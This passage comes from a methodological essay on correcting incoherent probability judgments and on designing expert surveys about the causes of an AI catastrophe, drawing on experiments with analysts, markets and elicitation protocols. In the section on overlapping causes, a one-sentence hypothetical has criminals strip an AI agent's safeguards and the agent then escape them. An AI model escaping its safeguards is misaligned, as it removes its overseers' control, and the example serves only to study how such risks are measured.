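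Predd and colleagues extend the result to every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect the best score by stating their true beliefs. They also prove that no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome, so the theorem offers no way to improve answers that are coherent but uninformed.

### Subtracting compared with dividing

Dividing has no such guarantee, and if the first event happens, it worsens the score from 0.500 to 0.514. But it does better than subtracting if either of the other events happens. It makes the average score worse only if the first event's true probability is above 58%. The forecaster said 50%, so dividing would improve the average score if that estimate was too high.

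Dividing has the same effect as subtracting and then pulling the answers toward equal shares. In this example, the first event is 10 points above its equal share of 33.3% after subtraction and 10/1.2 = 8.3 points above it after division. If the answers add up to S, dividing adds a pull weight (λ) of 1 − 1/S, which is 17% here.

Subtracting can give very wrong answers for unlikely events. The Tel Aviv physicians' averages for the heart attack patient were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Taking 16 points off each would leave −2% for death in hospital, so the nearest coherent answers are 0%, 9%, 38% and 52%. These imply that the patient can't die in hospital, even though they would get a better Brier score than the original averages whatever happened to him.

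Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. Under this rule, the nearest coherent answers come from multiplying the odds of every option by the same factor, which gives 6%, 13%, 33% and 48% for the physicians. This correction is exactly right if the excess arose as in the first support-theory example, where vagueness cut the support for the unnamed alternatives to a fixed percentage. Multiplying the odds is also safer than subtracting for a list that includes remote but terrible AI threats.

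### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested these adjustments on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They then judged the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answers with Bayes' theorem, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

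Half the analysts used a standard intelligence method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they compared each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. All the analysts answered the four questions one after another, so seeing the whole list was not enough to bring the total down to 100%. When the same analysts judged whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to 95% or 98% on average.

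The researchers measured how far the answers were from the correct ones:

| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | 23 points |
| After subtracting | 15 points |
| After dividing | 13 points |
| After subtracting, then averaging all 50 analysts | 9 points |

Subtracting cut the error by 35%, and averaging brought the reduction to 61%. These gains don't show that the analysts knew much. Mandel and colleagues also generated random answers, and subtracting cut the error in those by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. When they shuffled each analyst's own numbers among the tribes, the error was 16 points, compared with 13 for the real answers.

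The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% for each tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average, which is better than the typical analyst after subtraction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have been off by 9.5 points, almost matching the average of all 50 analysts.

Dividing probably beat subtracting because it moves answers closer to equal shares, and in this task equal shares happened to be closer to the truth than most analysts' answers were. If one AI threat is much more likely than the others, this extra shift toward equal shares could make the estimates worse. The researchers say that one set of correct answers isn't enough to show which method is better.

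A fixed-total format might have produced similar gains, since it would also have removed the excess. But the experiment didn't test that format, and people who have to split 100% may think about the options differently instead of just scaling down what they would have said.

### Using incoherence to find people who know

Incoherent answers can also help researchers decide whose estimates to trust. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* introduced a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions, and it performed well on real forecasting data. Later researchers gave more weight to people who contradicted themselves less. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested this on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people, and the weighting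 improved on the unweighted version.

The clearest explanation of why this works comes from an experiment in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013). They asked 58 students about 60 topics. For each topic, the students judged four related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Some students judged all four in a row. Others went through all the other topics before judging the next statement about the moon.

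Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalyzed the answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) and found that giving more weight to coherent students reduced the group's error by up to 21.4% compared with a simple average. The weighting helped most when related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers even an hour apart, but one who is guessing will probably contradict an earlier guess unless the questions appear together and make the contradiction obvious.

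In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics about their genes, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. Both reductions are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula, so a researcher who had to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller one.

Weighting people by coherence went wrong when they were coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, so their answers were perfectly coherent but far from correct. The strictest formulas sometimes gave these people most of the weight. Collins and colleagues advise researchers to avoid question formats that make coherence too easy.

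A fixed total is the extreme case because it makes everyone's answers coherent. In the tribe experiment, an analyst who had no idea and answered 50% four times would have received 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent analyst. With a required total of 100%, the same analyst would probably have answered 25% four times and received full weight. But weighting by coherence did slightly worse than a simple average in that experiment, so losing the differences in coherence would not have reduced accuracy.

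In the general-knowledge experiment, students' coherence on 59 topics was also of little use for deciding whom to trust on the 60th. A survey therefore could not reliably identify the best-informed AI experts by checking whether their answers about an unrelated subject, such as the moon landing, fit together.

### What a fixed total hides

In the linear model, a fixed total corrects some of the error in experts' estimates but not all of it. Suppose an expert's own view of four exclusive causes is 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and λ is 30% in both formats. Separate estimates move toward 50%, while fixed-total answers move toward 25%.

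| Threat | Expert's own view | Separate estimate | Separate estimate minus 7.5 points | Fixed-total answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Misuse | 25% | 32.5% | 25% | 25% |
| War caused by AI | 15% | 25.5% | 18% | 18% |
| Other | 10% | 22% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Sum | 100% | 130% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are identical because, in this model, fixing the total gives the same answers a researcher could get afterward by moving the separate estimates to the nearest coherent set. If the expert's own view is correct, the original separate estimates would add 0.031 to the expected Brier score, and the fixed-total answers would add 0.009. So the fixed-total format is more accurate than unadjusted separate estimates, but no more accurate than adjusted ones.

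The remaining error of 0.009 comes from the pull toward equal shares. The theorem can't remove it because the answers are already coherent. In this model, the 30-point excess in the separate estimates implies that λ is 30%, but λ can't be inferred from the fixed-total answers.

The result depends on λ being the same in both formats, and it may not be. Requiring a fixed total might make experts compare the threats more carefully, which would reduce the pull, or it might make the number of options more obvious, which would increase it. Only an experiment that used both formats could show which effect occurs.

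### Markets with money at stake

People might overcome partition dependence if mistakes cost them money. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* using prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%.

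In the first experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible results for each event into four ranges. One group saw the two lowest ranges combined into a single contract, and another saw the two highest combined. The Journalist's Resource, in a summary with the same title, gives an example about the temperature in Münster, Germany. One group priced "20 to 23.9°C" at 0.354 and "24°C or above" at 0.496, which add up to 0.85. The other group priced "20°C or above" at only 0.707.

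On average, the two separate contracts together cost 0.267 more than the combined one for financial events, 0.229 more for sports and 0.149 more for weather. Each group had three contracts, so in the linear model, splitting a range in two raises its total price by λ/3. If the prices in each market added up to 1, these gaps correspond to a λ of about 80%, 69% and 45%. If they added up to more than 1, some of the gap may have come from subadditivity.

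The bias also persisted with longer experience. In a second experiment, 456 people bet on basketball playoffs and the soccer World Cup over several weeks. Their estimates for split ranges typically totaled 20 percentage points more than for the combined range in basketball, and 15 percentage points more in soccer.

The researchers also looked at markets they hadn't set up. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the results adequately but were too close to equal probabilities. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the research covered well-informed traders at major financial institutions, and the horse-racing data included 6.3 million starts. Bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as expected if they start from equal shares. A horse's equal share is 20% in a field of five and 10% in a field of ten.

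The horse races are especially relevant to a fixed total because these bettors put their money into a shared pool. Each horse's share of the pool implies a probability, and the shares always add up to 100%. Many studies have found that long shots attract more money than their record of wins justifies, so probabilities that add up to 100% can still be miscalibrated, even when people have money at stake. However, individual bettors didn't have to divide 100% among the horses, and some may enjoy betting on long shots.

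Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that each of their four studies might have its own special explanation, but argue that only partition dependence explains all four. Their results don't show how much stronger the bias would be without money, but incentives and competition were not enough to remove it. Paying AI experts for accuracy is therefore unlikely to remove it either.

### How far this carries over to AI threats

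The theorem holds only if the researcher knows how the events are related, and AI threats often overlap. Suppose three threats that can occur together are estimated at 50%, 40% and 30%, and the first two both contribute to a catastrophe. Subtracting 6.67 points from each estimate would worsen the score from 0.70 to 0.82. That loss is nine times as large as the gain the theorem guarantees for exclusive events.

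Wording the threats as mutually exclusive would restore the guarantee, but the guaranteed improvement is very small when the absolute probabilities are small. If estimates of 6%, 3.5%, 1.5% and 1% add up to 12%, and the expert puts the overall risk at 10%, the nearest coherent answers lower each threat's estimate by 0.4 points and raise the overall risk to 10.4%. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00008. The method also changes all five numbers by the same amount, even if only one of them was wrong.

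The pull toward equal shares may be stronger for AI than in the laboratory. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as starting from the assumption that all options are equally likely, then combining it with a limited number of examples that come to mind. If that assumption counts as one example per option, someone judging four options has a λ of 4/(4 + 10) = 29% with ten real examples and 4/(4 + 2) = 67% with two. Experts have no past AI catastrophes to draw on, which also means nobody can check whether an adjustment that works for elections works for AI threats.

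*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* is the closest experiment to a direct comparison of formats. It compares ordinary probability estimates with ratios, in which people judge how many times more likely one event is than another, and cites earlier work in which ratios had an advantage. An expert who thinks misaligned AI is twice as likely as misuse, and misuse twice as likely as war, has implicitly given them shares of 57%, 29% and 14%, which add up to 100%. But the expert never divides a total among the options, so the method can't show how accurate a fixed-total question would be.

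None of the AI surveys described above used both formats for the same risk question and scored the answers. Forecasts of catastrophe couldn't have been scored, because the outcomes aren't known. Researchers could compare the formats now on AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark results or the number of reported cyberattacks. This would give some evidence about which format is more accurate for AI questions, but not for events as rare as the ones that matter most.

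## A survey design that measures and corrects the distortion

A survey can measure how strongly its list of threats pulls answers toward equal shares, even though nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Researchers would randomly split the panel in half, give each half a different list, and compare the answers. None of the AI surveys described above did this. The design below is a proposal that combines published methods for correcting probability judgments and for questioning experts.

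### Two lists for one panel

Each panelist assumes that AI has caused a catastrophe and divides 100% among the possible primary causes. Half of the panel sees three options: misaligned AI, misuse, and structural causes, which are pressures such as an arms race that end in disaster without anyone intending it. For the other half, the survey splits misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and all other misuse. Both halves see the same instructions, page layout and definitions of the other two causes.

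Suppose the experts' own views average 60%, 20% and 20%, and their pull weight (λ) is 40%. In the linear model, they would answer as follows:

| Threat | Experts' own view | Stated, three options | Stated, misuse split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 60% | 49.3% | 44% |
| Misuse | 20% | 25.3% | 36% |
| Structural causes | 20% | 25.3% | 20% |

The researchers see only the last two columns. Because they assigned the lists at random, the two halves should hold the same views on average, so the longer list is the likely reason that misuse gained 10.7 points. Misuse has one line out of three on the short list and three out of five on the long one. In the linear model, its share should therefore change by

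λ × (3/5 − 1/3)

which gives λ = 10.7/26.7 = 40%.

The researchers can then run the model backward. For a threat with m of the k lines,

own view = (stated share − λ × m/k) / (1 − λ)

For misaligned AI, the short list gives (49.3 − 13.3)/0.6 = 60%, and the long list gives (44 − 8)/0.6 = 60%. Both lists give 20% for misuse. On the long list, the correction widens misaligned AI's lead over misuse from 8 points to 40. The calculation has to use means because medians may not add up to 100%.

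The two halves will also differ by chance. Suppose individual answers for misuse have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is plausible given how much answers varied in the 2020 survey. The table shows how precisely panels of three sizes could estimate λ, and how that would affect the corrected share of misaligned AI.

| Number of experts | 95% interval for λ | Corrected share for misaligned AI |
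|---|---|---|
| 75, as in the 2020 survey | 15% to 65% | 52% to 80% |
| 272, as in the Delphi panel | 27% to 53% | 55% to 68% |
| 2,700, as in the AI Impacts survey | 36% to 44% | 58% to 62% |

The last column includes only the uncertainty about λ, so the real ranges would be wider. A panel of 75 could detect the pull but not correct for it with any precision. Splitting misuse into two options instead of three would make the intervals for λ 1.6 times as wide.

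### What could make the estimate wrong

The formula attributes the whole change to the number of lines, but naming biological attacks and cyberattacks may also remind experts of dangers they had overlooked. If there were no pull and this reminder raised misuse from 20% to 28%, the formula would still give a λ of 30%. Correcting the short list with that value would change accurate answers of 60%, 20% and 20% to 71%, 14% and 14%.

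A third group could help separate the two effects. Its list would split misuse into three lines by when attacks begin (January to April, May to August, and September to December), similar to the split into even and odd years suggested earlier. If misuse gets 36% on this list and 40% on the list that names types of attack, the names probably account for the extra 4 points. However, experts may recognize the calendar split as artificial, treat the three lines as one, and so show less pull than they would on an ordinary list.

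Measuring the effect of the names still wouldn't show whether they improved the answers or only made some dangers more vivid.

The formula also assumes that λ is the same for three options as for five. If experts first make noisy estimates and then scale them to total 100%, λ grows with the length of the list. With a 15% chance of misreading memory, λ would be 39% for the short list and 52% for the long one. Comparing the two lists would give an estimate of 58%, which is too high for either.

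Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both halves five options. One list splits misuse into three options, and the other splits misaligned AI into three. With the same beliefs and a λ of 40%, the second list would produce exactly 60% for misaligned AI and 20% each for misuse and structural causes, because misaligned AI happens to have three fifths of the options and, in the experts' view, three fifths of the risk. Misuse would get 36% on the first list and 20% on the second, a difference of λ × (3/5 − 1/5). This larger difference would give the same precision with fewer than half as many experts. Researchers could also check the model, since structural causes should get the same share on both lists.

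Comparing the three-option and five-option questions offers a different check. In the linear model, splitting misuse lowers the share of each other threat by 5.3 points. In the log-odds version, those shares would shrink in proportion to their size. If misuse still rose to 36%, misaligned AI would fall to 42.3% and structural causes to 21.7%. These figures are within 2 points of the linear ones, so a panel of 272 would be too small to tell the two models apart. Unpacking would also shrink the other threats' shares in proportion, so even a large survey could not use this check to distinguish unpacking from a log-odds pull.

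The list also pulls some experts more strongly than others. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports studies in which people who knew more about a subject showed less bias. In a hypothetical panel, half the experts have a λ of zero and give misaligned AI 80%, while the other half have a λ of 80% and believe the figure is 40%. The split-sample comparison correctly finds an average λ of 40%. But running the model backward gives 73% for misaligned AI, while the panel's own views average 60%, because the correction gives more weight to the experts with the lower λ. If those experts are better informed, 73% may be the more useful number, but it would be wrong to report it as the panel's average opinion.

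### Published ways to correct the answers

The split-sample design measures a panel's average pull. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* suggests a way to correct one person's answers. In the linear model, every answer to a yes-or-no question contains the same pull, λ/2, whether the question covers one threat or two, so subtracting one answer from another removes it.

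Take an expert with the same views and a λ of 40%, who supposes that a catastrophe has happened and judges its primary cause:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was it misaligned AI? | 56% |
| Was it misuse? | 32% |
| Was it a structural cause? | 32% |
| Was it misaligned AI or misuse? | 68% |
| Was it misuse or a structural cause? | 44% |

The first three answers sum to 120%. Subtracting the 32% for misuse from the 68% leaves 36% for misaligned AI. Subtracting the 32% for structural causes from the 44% leaves 12% for misuse, and subtracting the 32% for misuse from the same 44% leaves 12% for structural causes. The three differences sum to 60%, which is 1 − λ, and dividing each by 60% recovers the expert's views of 60%, 20% and 20%.

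The evidence that this method works was preliminary when the method was introduced. The method also depends on experts judging each question afresh. Someone who has just answered 32% twice may add the two and say 64% for "misuse or a structural cause". The subtraction then gives 32% again, which still contains all of the distortion.

*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) also corrects for carryover from earlier answers. Its model treats a stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's own view, an equal share for each option and two earlier answers. For example, if the expert's own view is 20%, the equal share is 33% and only one earlier answer, 60%, is counted, then weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give a stated probability of 28%.

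They applied the model to two sets of experts' answers. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Some anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they recommend correcting the answers afterward as well. Correcting an AI survey this way would require more data than estimating a single λ, because the model has more weights to estimate.

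Another approach is to let experts use their own categories. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* warns that forcing experts to use the same categories could make their probabilities less informative, and proposes a way to combine answers based on different ones. One AI expert might divide threats by who causes the harm (states, terrorists, companies) and another by the means (pathogens, cyberattacks). To compare their answers, researchers need to judge how the categories relate, such as what share of biological catastrophes states would cause.

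A more limited option is to let experts skip questions, as the method in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* allows. Neither approach is designed to remove the distortion within each expert's own list of threats.

Experts could also write their own options. The pull toward an even split doesn't distort answers when every line is equally likely, so the survey could ask each expert to keep dividing the likelier threats until all the lines seem about equally likely. Without that instruction, experts may give the most detail on the subject they know best. A specialist who holds the same views but lists four kinds of misuse alongside misaligned AI and structural causes would give misuse 39% instead of 20%.

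The closest tests of tailored options come from inflation surveys, in which people divide 100% among ranges such as "2% to 4%". *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reports large experiments in the United States and Germany. Shifting, compressing or expanding the ranges changed people's forecasts in the same way. *Households' probabilistic inflation expectations in high-inflation regimes* reports a randomized trial in a German central bank survey. The usual ranges suited low inflation, but when inflation was high, they led households to give probabilities that contradicted their own single-number forecasts. Moving the ranges upward made the two more consistent, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the answers became more accurate.

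Finally, a survey can divide the risk in stages. Experts first split 100% among broad causes and then split each cause among its types. The number of types can't affect the first split, so misuse would get 25% in the running example however many types it had. But the choice of broad causes would still affect the first split. If the first stage offered only "misuse" and "everything else", misuse would get 32%. Fox and colleagues found that grouping affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, so there is reason to expect the same in a staged survey.

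Adding stages also has other drawbacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break AI risks into chains of steps and ask experts about each one. They find narrow questions easier to answer and more useful for deciding where to intervene. But a detailed breakdown will miss some routes to disaster that an expert would have included in a broad estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined numbers might not describe any coherent scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes.

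Researchers could use the short-term AI questions to test these corrections as well as to compare the two formats. For example, experts could divide 100% among the developers that might lead a named benchmark next June. Half the panel would see one developer's models listed separately. If the corrected answers got better Brier scores than the original ones across many such questions, that would be some reason to trust the same correction for threats.

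### The order of the questions

The survey should ask its questions in this order:

1. The overall probability of an AI catastrophe.
2. The conditional shares, using one of the lists.
3. Separate estimates of the probability that each threat contributes to a catastrophe, for a random subsample.
4. A review of any contradictions, with a chance to revise.

The overall question comes first because a list of threats could influence the answer. The separate estimates come later, on a new page with the earlier answers hidden, because Prava and colleagues found that page layout affects bias. Even then, some experts will multiply their overall probability by their shares instead of estimating each threat anew. Asking part of the subsample for the separate estimates before the shares would show how much this matters.

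For the review, a computer can check each separate estimate against two limits. If an expert puts the overall risk at 10% and gives misaligned AI a 50% share, the separate estimate for misaligned AI should be at least 5% and at most 10%. An answer of 3% or 12% would contradict the expert's other answers. The survey should display the conflicting answers and let the expert decide which to change. Rescaling them automatically would hide the contradiction without resolving it. Researchers should keep the first answers and use them to estimate λ, because revision may remove the evidence of the distortion.

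This sequence resembles the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it as a modified Delphi process. Experts answer privately, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the questions, and then answer privately again. The researchers combine the final answers mathematically rather than aiming for consensus.

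The protocol asks for the lowest plausible probability of an event, then the highest, and then the best guess. This order encourages people to consider evidence for extreme values before they settle on a number. The guide also recommends holding back background information until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. An AI survey should therefore not show its panel the 2020 results until the panel has given its first answers.

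*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about natural resource management. Pooled judgments were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round improved accuracy further, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) gives the group a larger role. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes how experts receive training, practice on a toy problem, declare their interests and sources of evidence, and make individual judgments. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A SHELF meeting would suit the last stage of an AI survey. Holding it earlier would spoil the comparison between experts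 given different lists, because they would learn about each other's options. The discussion in IDEA would cause the same problem if held early.

*Eliciting Expert Judgements about a Set of Proportions* (Zapata-Vazquez, O'Hagan and Bastos, 2014) describes an extension of SHELF to sets of uncertain proportions that must sum to 1. The method deliberately collects more judgments than its statistical model needs. The extra judgments make experts think harder and show whether the model fits what they believe. The separate estimates would serve both purposes in this survey.

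Researchers already use IDEA for AI risk, mostly for questions about cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study in which cybersecurity experts saw the hardest benchmark task a hypothetical AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks linked benchmark scores to risk.

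The number of questions grows quickly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a written reason. The IDEA guide recommends at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The survey proposed here has at most 11 questions for an expert who sees five options and also gives separate estimates.

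Murray and colleagues also ran a small experiment relevant to the review stage. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, then sent all 12, with reasons, to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. This suggests that specialists don't just accept the numbers they are shown. But the experiment tested only one person, in a field with real incident data, and an expert on AI catastrophe has much less evidence to check a number against.

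Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers fill panels with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and showed a positive bias. Adding models to the split-sample survey would narrow the intervals, but λ would then partly describe the models instead of the experts.

### Overlapping causes and fixed pies

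The fixed-total question needs a rule for catastrophes with more than one cause. For example, criminals might strip an AI agent's safeguards, and the agent might then escape them. The resulting catastrophe counts as misuse if respondents must choose the cause that came first, but it might count as misaligned AI if they must choose the cause that would have been hardest to stop. Either rule makes the options exclusive, but the two can give different shares, so respondents and readers both need to know which rule the survey uses.

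The alternative is to add an option for "several causes". This spares experts an artificial choice, but the new option's share would also be pulled toward an equal split. With four options in total and a λ of 40%, "several causes" would get 10% even if the experts thought that such catastrophes never happen. If they believed the true share was 20%, it would get 22%. The option also doesn't identify which causes were involved. It is better to use an attribution rule for the shares and then ask, on a new page, how much of the risk assigned to each cause also involves another one. The answers would show how much the sum of the separate estimates should exceed the overall probability.

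Researchers should also state whether the total is fixed. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk rated, from −2 to +2, whether their community should put fewer or more resources into various problems. Preventing people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, while preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. A commenter suggested that some respondents had assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another, and that others had voted to expand nearly everything.

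If so, the −0.14 has no clear meaning. Someone who wants to double spending on human power grabs and leave spending on misaligned AI unchanged would score misaligned AI 0. With a fixed budget, the same priorities would call for a negative score, because the extra money would have to come from other problems. Adding a sentence such as "assume that total spending stays the same" to the question would have made the answers comparable. Asking a random half of respondents to assume a fixed budget and the other half to assume a growing one would also have shown how much the assumption matters.
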